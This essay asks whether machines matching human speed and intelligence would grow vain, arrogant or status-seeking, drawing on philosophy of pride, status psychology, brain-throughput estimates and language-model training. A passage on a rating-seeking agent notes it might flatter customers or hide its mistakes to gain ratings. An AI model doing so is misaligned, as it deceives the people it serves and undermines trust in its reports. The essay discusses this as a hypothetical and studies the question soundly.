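# Would computers that match the human mind in speed and intelligence become vain or seek status?

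## The question, and what vanity, arrogance and status-seeking are

Many people expect sufficiently advanced computers to show the human traits of vanity, arrogance and status-seeking. They usually reason that a machine that thinks as fast or as well as a person will notice how good it is, form a high opinion of itself, and want others to share that opinion. Philosophers have long discussed what vanity and arrogance are, and psychologists have measured pride, narcissism and the desire for status in people. More recently, researchers have given some of the same tests to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, so part of the question can now be studied by experiment.

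There is some reason to expect such computers to become vain or seek status. For most of history, only humans could hold a conversation, do algebra and plan a career, and humans care a good deal about what others think of them. But we can't tell from humans alone which human feature makes them care. It could be intelligence, or speed, meaning how much information a brain or computer processes per second (its cognitive throughput). It could also be something else, such as a childhood, a reputation to keep up, ancestors who did better when others respected them, or a language full of boasts and insults. A computer could match the human mind in speed and intelligence without having any of those other features, though it could share quite a few of them if engineers trained it on human writing.

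Two psychologists, Tracy and Laurin (2015), in *Will Thinking Machines Think About Themselves?*, put the cause among those other features. They argue that the human self developed under pressure to get along with others, attain status and be liked, and that it includes a motive to protect and enhance itself. A machine might develop such a self under similar pressures, so they imagine machines that control their own supply of electricity and bandwidth and must compete and form alliances to keep it. Even then, because machines could read each other's contents directly, their selves might merge into something collective, like an ant colony. The essay is short and speculative, and its scenario depends heavily on the assumption that machines control their own resources. In that scenario, a self would develop almost entirely because of competition and dependence on others, with extra speed or intelligence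 contributing very little.

### What a system can do, what it wants, and how it comes across

Capability is what a system can do across tasks, whatever it wants. A locksmith can use the same skill to let in a tenant who lost his keys or to rob him. Motivation is what a system's behaviour is directed at, whatever its skill. Two students may revise equally hard for a chemistry exam, one because she loves chemistry and the other because his father has promised him a car. Character is a system's stable dispositions in how it acts and presents itself. A colleague who interrupts everybody in every meeting has a character trait, but it is weak evidence of how good he is at his job or what he wants out of life.

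People regularly infer one of these from another, often sensibly, since someone who speaks with assurance often knows the subject. The inference is much less reliable with machines, because engineers can change how a system talks without changing what it can do.

An agent has a final goal when it pursues something for its own sake, and an instrumental goal when it pursues something only because it helps to reach another goal. Most people who play a record want to hear the music for its own sake, but people usually wait at a bus stop only to get somewhere else. The two kinds of goal can look identical from outside. The way to tell them apart is to see whether the agent still pursues the thing when it no longer helps to reach another goal. For example, most people would stop waiting at bus stops if buses picked them up at home.

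Words like "want" and "concern" can describe how a system tends to act without implying that it has an inner life. A system is concerned with its ratings, in this sense, if it acts to raise them in many different situations, finds another route when something blocks the first, and gives up other things for higher ratings. The definitions below describe dispositions, so they apply whether or not a machine feels anything when a user praises it, which is an open question.

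### Pride, vanity, arrogance and narcissism

Much of the older writing treats vanity and arrogance as versions of pride. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), separated the cause of pride from its object. If a man is proud of his beautiful house, the house is the cause, but the object, where his attention ends up, is himself. In the later *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume described the mechanism as a double relation of ideas and sentiments. The idea of the house leads to the idea of its owner, and the pleasure the house gives leads to a similar pleasure, which is the pride. Without the connection to himself, the man would like the house but not be proud of it. On this account, a system with no representation of itself cannot be proud of anything, however good its work. Hume's account also requires a pleasant feeling, and whether machines could have one remains an open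 question.

Modern psychology has arrived at much the same requirement. In *Emerging Insights Into the Nature and Function of Pride*, Tracy and Robins (2007) suggest that pride takes self-awareness and a stable picture of oneself, so only humans and possibly the great apes experience it. Children first experience it at about two and a half. When Tracy and Robins asked people for words to do with pride, the answers fell into two clusters, which they named authentic pride (words like "accomplished" and "confident") and hubristic pride (words like "arrogant" and "conceited"). They also proposed that people tend towards authentic pride when they put a success down to effort, and towards hubristic pride when they put the same success down to ability.

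If that last part were right, accurate self-knowledge could make a highly capable computer conceited, because it would have to credit its successes to its ability. Later evidence mostly goes against this. Dickens and Robins (2020), in *Pride*, pooled 94 samples with about 65,000 people. In the seven samples that measured it, the correlation between hubristic pride and crediting success to ability was close to zero (−.02), while authentic pride correlated with crediting ability at .29. The broader distinction held up better, since the two kinds of pride barely correlate with each other (.13). Nearly all of these data are self-reports, mostly from North American students, and people report on the hubristic scale how often they feel smug, snobbish or arrogant, which the most arrogant may be the least ready to admit. But in these data, people who credit their success to ability are not especially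 conceited.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a different distinction, between two kinds of self-love, in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). *Amour de soi* is any animal's concern for its own preservation. *Amour-propre* is a concern for how one compares with others, which Rousseau thought arose only in society. The distinction is useful for thinking about machines because people tend to confuse the two. If a computer guarded its own power supply, it would show something like *amour de soi*, but we could not conclude that it minded being second best.

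Vanity is a form of *amour-propre*. It is excessive concern with being admired by others as an end in itself. The philosophers Jay Wood and Robert Roberts once defined it similarly, as an "excessive" concern to be well regarded. In a later conference draft, *Humility and Understanding*, Wood and Roberts (2017) instead locate the fault in what the vain person is after. They call this self-importance, meaning the importance a person seems to gain when others applaud, envy or fear him. Roberts (2017), in *Humility and the Vices of Pride*, accordingly classes vanity under "empty self-display". He argues that everybody needs love and respect from others, and that the vain person seeks awe and applause instead.

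Caring about other people's opinions is therefore not enough to make someone vain. Wood and Roberts cite Abraham Lincoln, who at 23 told voters that his great ambition was to earn their esteem by being worthy of it. A vain candidate would have been happy with the esteem alone. The older, quantitative definition is probably more useful for machines, because an experimenter can measure how much a system gives up for applause, such as how much accuracy or how much of the task its user set. An experiment on self-importance is much harder to picture.

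Arrogance is claiming more worth, knowledge or entitlement than one has, and treating others accordingly. The treatment of others is the more important part. Tiberius and Walker (1998), in *Arrogance*, argue that arrogance is a way of dealing with people. The arrogant person concludes from his own excellence that others owe him deference and have nothing to offer him, and he arranges his relations with them as a hierarchy in which he accepts little from those below him. Tiberius and Walker reach this view by ruling out three others. Arrogance can't just be a high opinion of one's talents, since a talented person may hold that opinion with good reason. Nor can it be a mistakenly high opinion, because Garry Kasparov, then the best human chess player, struck them as arrogant even though he was right about his chess. Nor can it be an inflated view of oneself as a person, because Mr Darcy in *Pride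 and Prejudice* really is superior by the standards of the neighbours who find him insufferable. Roe (2023), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Arrogance*, likewise defends the view that arrogance is essentially interpersonal.

This fits the definition because Darcy expects too much deference. He judges his education and income fairly, but his neighbours don't owe him the deference he expects for them. Roberts describes another case, which the definition misses, of a person who claims only privileges he has, but claims them in order to feel important. That may well be arrogance, but an observer could hardly detect it in a person, let alone in a machine.

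Self-confidence is the trait most easily mistaken for arrogance. Tiberius and Walker discuss the tennis player Martina Hingis, who said after a great season that she sometimes wondered what was left to improve. Although the remark sounds arrogant, they take her friendships with many of the players she regularly beat as some evidence that she did not see them as inferiors. How someone treats others is therefore better evidence of arrogance than self-praise, which is weak evidence. A language model is not arrogant merely because it reports, correctly, that it can solve integrals faster than most people.

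Narcissism is a trait measured in personality psychology that combines grandiosity, entitlement and a wish for admiration. It overlaps with arrogance in the entitlement and with vanity in the wish for admiration, so you can't tell from a high score alone whether a person is arrogant or vain. Dickens and Robins found that narcissism correlates about equally with authentic pride (.37) and hubristic pride (.35), so it isn't a synonym for hubristic pride. Psychologists have studied vanity much less. According to *A Narcissism/Vanity Distinction?*, there is little research on how vanity relates to pride, because earlier work treated the two as more or less the same.

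### Status, dominance and prestige

Status is standing that consists in the respect and deference others give. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, describes it as a position in a hierarchy that results from accumulated acts of esteem, honour and respect. Nobody can have status alone or award it to themselves. A job title helps, but a manager whose staff ignore her has little status despite her title.

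Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two ways to rank above others: dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and prestige, which is deference that people give freely. On their theory, prestige grew out of learning, because people defer to the skilled in order to stay close to them and copy them. Cheng (2019), in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, adds that the prestigious person supplies something in return, such as knowledge or help with a common project. A school bully therefore has dominance but not the prestige of a guitarist whom other students admire. Dominance and prestige also seem to go with different kinds of pride. In the pooled data of Dickens and Robins, hubristic pride correlates with dominance at .42 and with prestige at −.12, while authentic pride correlates with prestige at .50 and with dominance at only .20.

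Status-seeking is behaviour directed at gaining or keeping such standing, for whatever reason. Wood and Roberts point out that people may seek status to win an election or to get a job that supports a family, and that this need not come from vanity. Nearly everyone with a career seeks status in this sense. So status-seeking in a machine would not by itself be evidence of vanity, and the two halves of the title question could have different answers.

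### What each trait requires of a mind

Vanity, arrogance and status-seeking differ mainly in which of three things they involve. The first is a self-representation, meaning stored information that a system uses as information about itself. The second is a model of what others think of the system. The third is concern for that opinion for its own sake.

| Trait | Representation of itself | Model of what others think of it | Concern for that opinion for its own sake |
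|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Yes | Not strictly | No |
| Arrogance | Yes, ranked against others | No; a view of what others owe it is enough | No |
| Vanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narcissism | Yes | Yes, for the wish for admiration | Yes, for the wish for admiration |
| Seeking prestige as a means | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seeking dominance as a means | Yes | Only whether others will give way | No |

A person can be arrogant without being vain, though the row for arrogance may look wrong because people so often use the two words together. At the village ball in *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy is rude because he thinks the villagers' opinions are worth very little, and he does not want their applause. If anything, contempt for other people's judgement makes their admiration less worth having, so a thoroughly arrogant person has less reason than most to be vain about what they think, though he may still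 be vain in front of the few he regards as equals. Ordinary usage partly supports this, as *Evidence for arrogance* reports that people associate arrogant behaviour more often with dismissing others than with boasting.

Vanity, by contrast, requires an interest in being admired. Someone without that interest may still have an absurdly high opinion of himself, but he is not vain in this sense. Tiberius and Walker use "vanity" more broadly, for an excessively high opinion of oneself, though they say in a note that this is not a full analysis. On their usage, he would be vain. English allows both senses. The narrower one suits the present question better because people worry about the motive, and a machine could overestimate itself through a plain error, with no motive behind it.

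The columns of the table also cover different parts of the problem. A system's representation of itself can be quite simple; a robot arm that tracks the position of its own joints has a crude one. Modelling what others think is largely a matter of capability, and a more intelligent system will tend to do it better, but caring about their opinion is a matter of motivation. It is fairly easy to see how intelligence could supply a machine with the first two ingredients of vanity, so the main question is whether it could also supply the third.

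### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that engineers train to continue text. In the first stage, the network predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous amount of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make what the writer actually put a little more likely. After many such steps, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including arguments, apologies and bragging. The human writing it learns from is full of the patterns of human hierarchy, as Barkett notes. The second stage usually turns the network into an assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce many answers of its own. People compare or score these answers, or an automated judge scores them, such as a second model or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs.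 An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to write a rule about pride or modesty at either stage, so any such disposition has to come from the text, the judgements, or the instructions that a company or user gives the finished model.

### Four test cases

A chess program that never resigns plays on in hopeless positions because nobody wrote a rule for giving up. It calculates moves, scores each resulting position, and plays the move with the best score, however bad that score is. A club player who makes a grandmaster play on for forty moves in a hopeless position may look arrogant, as though he refused to admit that he could lose. The program has no representation of itself as a player, and its calculation includes the opponent only as a source of replies. Tiberius and Walker describe a strong player at a chess club who grabs the pieces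 during someone else's analysis and sneers at every suggestion. He is arrogant because of the sneering, not because of his strength, and the program has nothing that corresponds to the sneering, even though it might beat him every time.

A program that states false answers with confidence is a harder case. If a language model states flatly that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it has made a mistake about Australia but has not yet made a claim about itself. If it adds that it is certain, it claims more knowledge than it has, which meets the first half of the definition of arrogance. Whether it meets the second half, treating others as inferiors, depends on how it responds to correction. A model that drops the answer as soon as a user objects, as some do even with correct answers, treats nobody as an inferior. A model that dismissed corrections across many topics, from well-informed and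 confused users alike, would be hard to distinguish from an arrogant person by its dispositions alone. Neither behavior shows vanity without separate evidence that the system uses the confident tone to win admiration and wants the admiration for its own sake.

A chatbot may boast only because its operator told it to. If a company opens every conversation with a hidden instruction to play a conceited genius, the boasting belongs to the persona, the character that a language model presents in a conversation, and it stops when the instruction is deleted. Tiberius and Walker allow for mismatches in both directions between how people act and what their character is. Some insecure people act superior without believing they are, and they are not truly arrogant. Someone else might hold everyone in contempt and hide it because he is paid to, and his character is still flawed. So the sensible test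 for a chatbot is whether it keeps boasting when the instruction changes, and whether it gives anything up for the sake of praise. However, if a user only ever meets the chatbot with the instruction in place, the combination of model and instruction has a stable disposition to boast. One can fairly say that this combination has a boastful character, as long as one doesn't also claim that the underlying model wants to be admired.

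The last case is an agent, meaning here a program that carries out long tasks on its own, that wants good ratings because they bring it work. This is status-seeking, since the agent directs its behaviour at the approval of the people who rate it, which requires some record of its own ratings and some idea of what pleases those people. Wood and Roberts describe a close human counterpart, a scholar who claims credit for past achievements in a grant application so that she can do more research, and they see nothing vain in it. If we again cut the link, so that work arrived regardless of ratings, this agent would stop seeking them, while a vain one would carry on. If the agent could instead raise its score by editing a database, without impressing anyone, that would serve its purpose just as well, but a vain agent would still want people to be impressed. Seeking ratings only to get work can still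 do harm, since an agent may flatter customers or hide its mistakes to get them. The agent's motive might also change. Musicians who begin by seeking good reviews to get bookings sometimes end up caring more about the reviews, and it is an open question whether training could do something similar to a machine.

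## Does processing speed bring any motive with it?

The simplest version of the worry is that a computer might start to care about the things people care about once it processes as much per second as a brain does. To test this, we need to know whether any computer is that fast. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, but large computers have already passed most of them.

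### Estimates of the brain's speed

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled the estimate up to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

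The last multiplication is the least reliable, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec also gave neuron counts, about 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling up by neurons instead of volume would have meant multiplying by 1,000, for a result of 10¹², a hundred times less. He checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its chess processing was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But that efficiency was a guess, and an estimate ten times higher would have passed the same check with a guess of 1/300.

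In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. He wrote that he based his estimates on brain regions that researchers had already simulated. In 1999 he had reached the same number by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

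The most careful estimate is probably in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. His preferred method also counts connections. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and he estimates that each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs one arithmetic operation to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Allowing for more complicated processes in and around the synapse raises the upper end to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

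The estimates differ so widely partly because they assume different firing rates. Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations per second for each connection and Carlsmith allows at most one signal per second, which accounts for a factor of at least 200. Carlsmith bases his limit on the brain's energy budget. He cites a calculation that neurons firing 1.8 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

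Researchers also disagree about how much biological detail matters. In a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that Carlsmith discusses, the computing power required ranges from 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Researchers could settle this by simulating a brain and seeing how much detail it takes, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like even a tiny worm with 302 neurons across a wide range of situations, although biologists have had a map of that worm's neural connections since 1986.

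All these figures concern work inside the brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) instead estimate how much information reaches people's behaviour. Their figure is about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, types two words a second, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Most of the other activities they reviewed fall between about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, and about 50, for recognising objects. By contrast, the senses take in about a billion bits per second, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap.

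*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this number covers only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so a typist adds information by pressing a different key but not by pressing the same key harder. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published comment in which he and a colleague add that this control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. For conscious tasks, however, he finds the argument convincing. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, a home WiFi network at 100 megabits per second would still carry ten thousand times as much, although a router only passes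 bits along and doesn't choose between actions.

### How computers compare

Carlsmith compared his estimates with two computers in use in 2020. The V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. Dividing one number by the other gives the following.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | V100 chips needed to match it | Brains that Fugaku could match |
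|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.1 | 40,000 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 4,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 400 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 | 20 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | 4 |

These comparisons are rough because an instruction, a calculation and an arithmetic operation aren't quite the same unit, and because a computer reaches its peak rate only if its memory can keep up. Since 2020, the fastest supercomputers have passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's high end. So large computers have probably matched the brain's throughput for some years. The main objection is that the brain needs something like 10²¹ operations per second, in which case matching one person would take 2,500 Fugakus.

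### Kurzweil's forecast of machines with feelings

Kurzweil expected emotions to follow. He wrote that within a quarter of a century machines would show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills, and would very convincingly claim to have feelings. He thought that in practice people would accept these claims, and added, "They'll get mad if we don't." A machine that got angry when people doubted its feelings would at least be easily offended, which is close to being proud.

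Kurzweil's forecast assumed that by around 2020 a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power. At the price of a V100, the required 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second would have cost about $2 million in 2020, so he was too optimistic about the price, though the computing power did exist. The forecast also depended on software, which he said mattered more. He called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence.

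Kurzweil's main plan for getting the software was to copy it from the human brain. The copy would include human emotions and whatever vanity the original person had, and the computer's speed would only determine how quickly the copy ran. Kurzweil also mentioned other ways to make intelligent software, such as hand-written rules, neural networks and simulated evolution, but he gave no separate argument that programs made in those ways would have human emotions. People who read his forecast as a prediction that sufficiently fast computers will become emotional leave out its main premise, that the software would be copied from a human brain.

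### The same program at different speeds

There is also a more direct argument that speed adds no motive. A computer's clock determines how many of a program's steps happen in a second. If an engineer moves the program to a computer a thousand times slower and gives it the same inputs in the same order, it goes through the same steps and produces the same outputs later. Moravec describes vision programs that took about an hour to find objects in a cluttered bin on a 10-MIPS computer. A 10,000-MIPS computer would find the same objects in less than four seconds.

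Let *s* be everything the program has stored at some step, and let *x* be its input at that step, including any random numbers it uses. The program determines its next stored state, *f*(*s*, *x*), and its next action, *g*(*s*, *x*). Neither function depends on how many seconds a step takes, so two runs that begin in the same state and receive the same inputs will contain the same actions in the same order, even at different speeds. In the sense used here, we can attribute a preference to a program only on the basis of what it does across different situations, so a change of speed can't give it a preference for applause or remove one it already has.

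I think any computer scientist would agree that this argument is sound only if the inputs are the same. Often they aren't, because the world doesn't slow down along with the program.

Suppose a chess program has one minute for each move. A computer a thousand times faster can examine about a thousand times as many positions in that minute. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so if the program tried every one, the extra speed would let it look about two moves further ahead (35 × 35 = 1,225). Real chess programs gain more than that because they skip most of the bad moves. The faster computer will often play a better move, but its goal is still to win. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider moves one at a time, and that a player who could consider them all in parallel would have a powerful advantage in a timed match. That ability would presumably not give the player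 a new reason to play.

Looking further ahead can, however, reveal new ways to achieve existing goals. The agent that seeks good ratings to get work, for example, must first discover that ratings bring work, and on a slower computer it might not do so before the deadline.

Speed also changes how a program interacts with slower beings. Tournaments of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, let machines compete with humans only if the machines are slowed to a rate of action that humans can sustain. Zheng and Meister suggest that once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild roads for machines that think at kilobits per second, and that people should then keep off them, just as snails should keep off highways. For a computer that works a thousand times faster than a person, waiting ten seconds for a reply is like a person waiting nearly three hours. Many people would become impatient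 with a colleague that slow, and some would become contemptuous.

A program has a reason to avoid waiting for people only if the wait interferes with one of its goals. If it has a deadline, it might well stop asking people for their opinions, as an arrogant colleague would. But if it starts consulting them again once the deadline is gone, it was only saving time.

Finally, speed affects which programs people can make. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games during its training. Played one after another at an hour each, these games would have taken about 570 years. If some kind of training gives a program a motive, fast hardware will have contributed by making the training practical. But the same training on slow hardware would eventually produce the same motive.

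### Speed, instinct and retaliation

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, goes further and argues that speed makes some human-like motives, such as retaliation, less necessary. If you punch a person in the nose, his adrenaline rises and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. It would be surprising if the AI thought of hitting back, because hurting the attacker does not in itself serve the AI's goals. Retaliation is useful only because people are less likely to hit someone they think will hit back, and the AI would have to understand quite a lot about people to see this.

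Processing speed affects whether an AI that did understand this would be better off with an instinct to hit back. By Yudkowsky's figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a person who reacts in half a second has time for only about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel and relying on reactions prepared in advance. A 2 GHz processor takes two billion steps a second, ten million times as many as a neuron, so it has time to work out afresh whether hitting back would serve its goals. Yudkowsky guesses that a built-in instinct would make the reaction between 0.01% and 1% faster. But the AI would sometimes hit back when doing so damaged its own goals, so judged by those goals, the gain in speed would not be worth it.

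He says the same reasoning holds for human instincts in general, which would include vanity. People tend to enjoy praise whether or not it is useful at that moment. A fast enough machine could instead work out whether a good reputation would help with each task, and ignore its reputation when it wouldn't.

However, speed is only part of the argument. Yudkowsky mainly explains the human retaliation instinct by saying that it evolved before general intelligence did and that genes can't store a line of reasoning. He considers this a complete explanation by itself. The slowness of neurons then explains why the instinct is still useful to us. So a fast machine may not need such an instinct, but it could still have one for another reason.

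Today's neural networks are a good test because they run on very fast hardware yet rely heavily on reactions prepared in advance. Training does an enormous amount of computation once and stores the results in the network's adjustable numbers. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. In 1998, Moravec predicted a similar arrangement, in which big computers at the factory would do the learning and manufacturers would copy the resulting settings into robots with much less powerful processors.

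A language model also takes few steps in sequence. To produce each word, it typically passes its input through a few dozen to a few hundred layers, each of which does a lot of arithmetic in parallel. This makes it more like the brain, as Yudkowsky describes it, than like the machine he had in mind, which had 32 processors and took billions of steps in sequence. He foresaw that later AIs might match the brain's parallelism, but he assumed they could still check their reactions against their goals. Many current models can do something like this by writing out their reasoning before they answer. But the same stored numbers produce each word of that reasoning, so a bias in the stored reactions could also affect the check.

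Checking can also take a lot of computation. Yudkowsky notes that an extra step adds almost none if it runs once, but can add a lot inside a loop that repeats it many times. A company whose chatbot answers a hundred million messages a day pays for any extra reasoning a hundred million times, so it has a good commercial reason to want the right reaction stored in advance.

The largest difference is who chooses the AI's instincts. Yudkowsky pictures an AI that already has goals and considers whether to give itself an instinct. In a neural network, training produces the reactions, usually before the system can weigh anything. Yudkowsky comes close to this case in a footnote, where he says that a fairly stupid AI could retrieve the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature, but might just as easily burst into tears. A language model, which learns from human writing, is much closer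 to the AI in the footnote than to the one in the main text. His argument is still a good reason to think that a fast machine that designed its own motives would not choose to be vain, but we can infer very little from it about a machine whose motives come from training.

### Fast computers already in use

In 1998, Moravec observed that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's processing speed, and that their owners used them mostly for physics simulations. Supercomputers are now several thousand times faster than that estimate, and scientists still use them for work such as weather forecasting. A weather program can't be vain because it has no representation of itself or of what anyone thinks of it, and running it faster has only produced quicker and more detailed forecasts. Unless the brain needs far more operations than Carlsmith thinks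 likely, matching its processing speed doesn't produce vanity by itself.

It's much weaker evidence about fast computers that run more intelligent programs. Weather programs aren't minds, and it's reasonable to think speed might matter once a program can plan, talk and think about itself, but that shifts the explanation from speed to intelligence. Speed can't explain why two intelligent programs on the same hardware differ in character. For example, a company can run a modest chatbot and a boastful one on the same chip, at the same number of operations per second.

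## Why people seek status, and whether cleverer people seek it more

Many psychologists and biologists think people want status, much as they like sugar, because ancestors who wanted it left more children. Another possible explanation is that people, the most intelligent animals we know of, care a great deal about what others think because they are intelligent. If so, a computer as intelligent as a person might come to care too.

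### How natural selection could make people want status

Our ancestors lived in groups, and the members of a group often want the same food or the same mate. Fighting over it every time would use up energy and risk injury, even for the winner. A hierarchy prevents most of the fights, because each member has a fair idea of who would win. Members near the top then get more of whatever is scarce. Humans can also rise through prestige, by being good at something others need. If a hunter is good enough, people defer to him to stay on good terms with him, and some of them will feed him if he breaks a leg.

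Suppose that some people are born slightly more eager for respect than others, and that their children tend to inherit this. If the eager ones gain more mates and allies, they will leave slightly more surviving children. In the simplest model, if an inherited trait gives its carriers 1% more children, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation. For the trait to spread from one person in a thousand to 999 in a thousand, that ratio must grow about a millionfold, which takes about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years. The desire for status must depend on many genes and on upbringing, so the model shows only that a very small advantage can be enough to spread a trait through a population.

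These ancestors did not need to know that respect leads to children. Someone who enjoyed respect and hated humiliation would pursue respect even when he could see no benefit, and he would often do better than someone who tried to work out the benefit each time. So although status helped people reproduce, they could come to want it for its own sake. Vanity involves this desire, and intelligence does not obviously produce it.

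Tracy and Laurin argue that the motive to protect and enhance the self pushes people to become the kind of person others like, respect and grant power to. A boy who is ashamed after his friends catch him cheating at cards has a reason to stop, even if nobody punishes him. Tracy and Laurin add that having a self also lets people understand that others have selves, which empathy and cooperation require.

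### Evidence that people want status for its own sake

Nobody can go back and watch our ancestors compete, but psychologists can check whether people today have the kind of motive that the evolutionary account predicts. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed several hundred studies to find out. They counted a motive as fundamental if it met four criteria:

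- Satisfying or frustrating it affects people's long-term well-being and health, and not only their mood.
- It drives a wide range of behaviour, in many kinds of situations.
- It does not derive from another motive, as a desire for ice cream derives from hunger.
- It appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

There is extensive evidence that people with more status are happier. Across studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, the average standardised coefficient linking status to happiness was .45, which is large for psychology. When business students graduated and moved into jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status. People with low status also tend to have worse health. In one experiment, researchers exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days, and those with lower standing in their communities were more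 likely to develop an infection.

In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven out of ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title, and some file clerks preferred the title "data storage specialist". Anderson and colleagues retell a story about a company whose vice presidents all had identical offices with a one-pen desk set. One of them switched to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three-pen sets. The prospect of losing status is stressful. An analysis of 208 studies found that tasks in which others might judge people badly raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without an audience.

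The third criterion, whether people want status for its own sake, matters most for vanity. In every study in the review that measured both status and acceptance, status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for acceptance. People also do things for status that make them less likeable, such as praising themselves and refusing to ask for help. These findings count against the view of some psychologists, including Mark Leary, that people want status only because they want others to accept and like them.

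But this rules out only one possible source of the motive. People might still want status for the money, influence and favours that come with it, and controlling for how well liked they are would not reveal this. A better test is whether people will give up money for status that brings nothing else. Anderson and colleagues mention an experiment in their review in which people in five countries gave up money for applause. The amount varied by country. This is very close to the test for vanity described earlier, though giving up a little money for applause is not excessive.

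Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on the fourth criterion is thinner. The largest study covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that those who felt respected were happier in every region. But its questions were whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and a person can say yes to both without ranking above anybody. *Striving for superiority*, a follow-up to the review, describes a more direct test, in which the 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it.

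Some people don't seem to want the top position. In one study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in a laboratory group, but in another, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of real groups they belonged to. Later experiments suggested that people chose a lower rank when they thought the group expected them to, though a modest person might also say this.

I find the review fairly convincing on its main point, that most people want respect and that this isn't just a wish for friends.

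This research is weaker evidence for a desire to dominate. Anderson and colleagues left out studies of dominance, and note that few if any scholars think people have a basic need to influence others through fear. They also report that the desire for power varies a lot, and that some people actively avoid having it. The competitiveness described in *Striving for superiority* concerns respect and deference, not intimidation. So the best evidence for a universal motive is for something milder than a desire to dominate, and rather closer to vanity.

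The review also suggests that people would probably learn to pursue status even without an evolved motive, because groups reward those who have it with attention, privileges and influence. A child who gets more help and better seats whenever others admire her may come to seek admiration out of habit. Both explanations could be partly true, and well-being surveys can't distinguish between them. The difference matters for machines because they have no evolutionary ancestors but may well learn from rewards.

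### The argument that machines will lack the motive

Several scientists have used the evolutionary account to argue that intelligent machines have no reason to care about rank. Put in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. People want status because natural selection built the motive into them.
2. The motive is separate from intelligence, which only helps people to satisfy it.
3. Machines do not descend from creatures that competed for mates and allies.
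4. Therefore, intelligence alone will not make a machine want status.

The conclusion leaves open whether a machine could acquire the motive to seek status from something other than intelligence, such as its training.

In 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists about machines that think, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*). He suggested that AI might just as well develop along what he called female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

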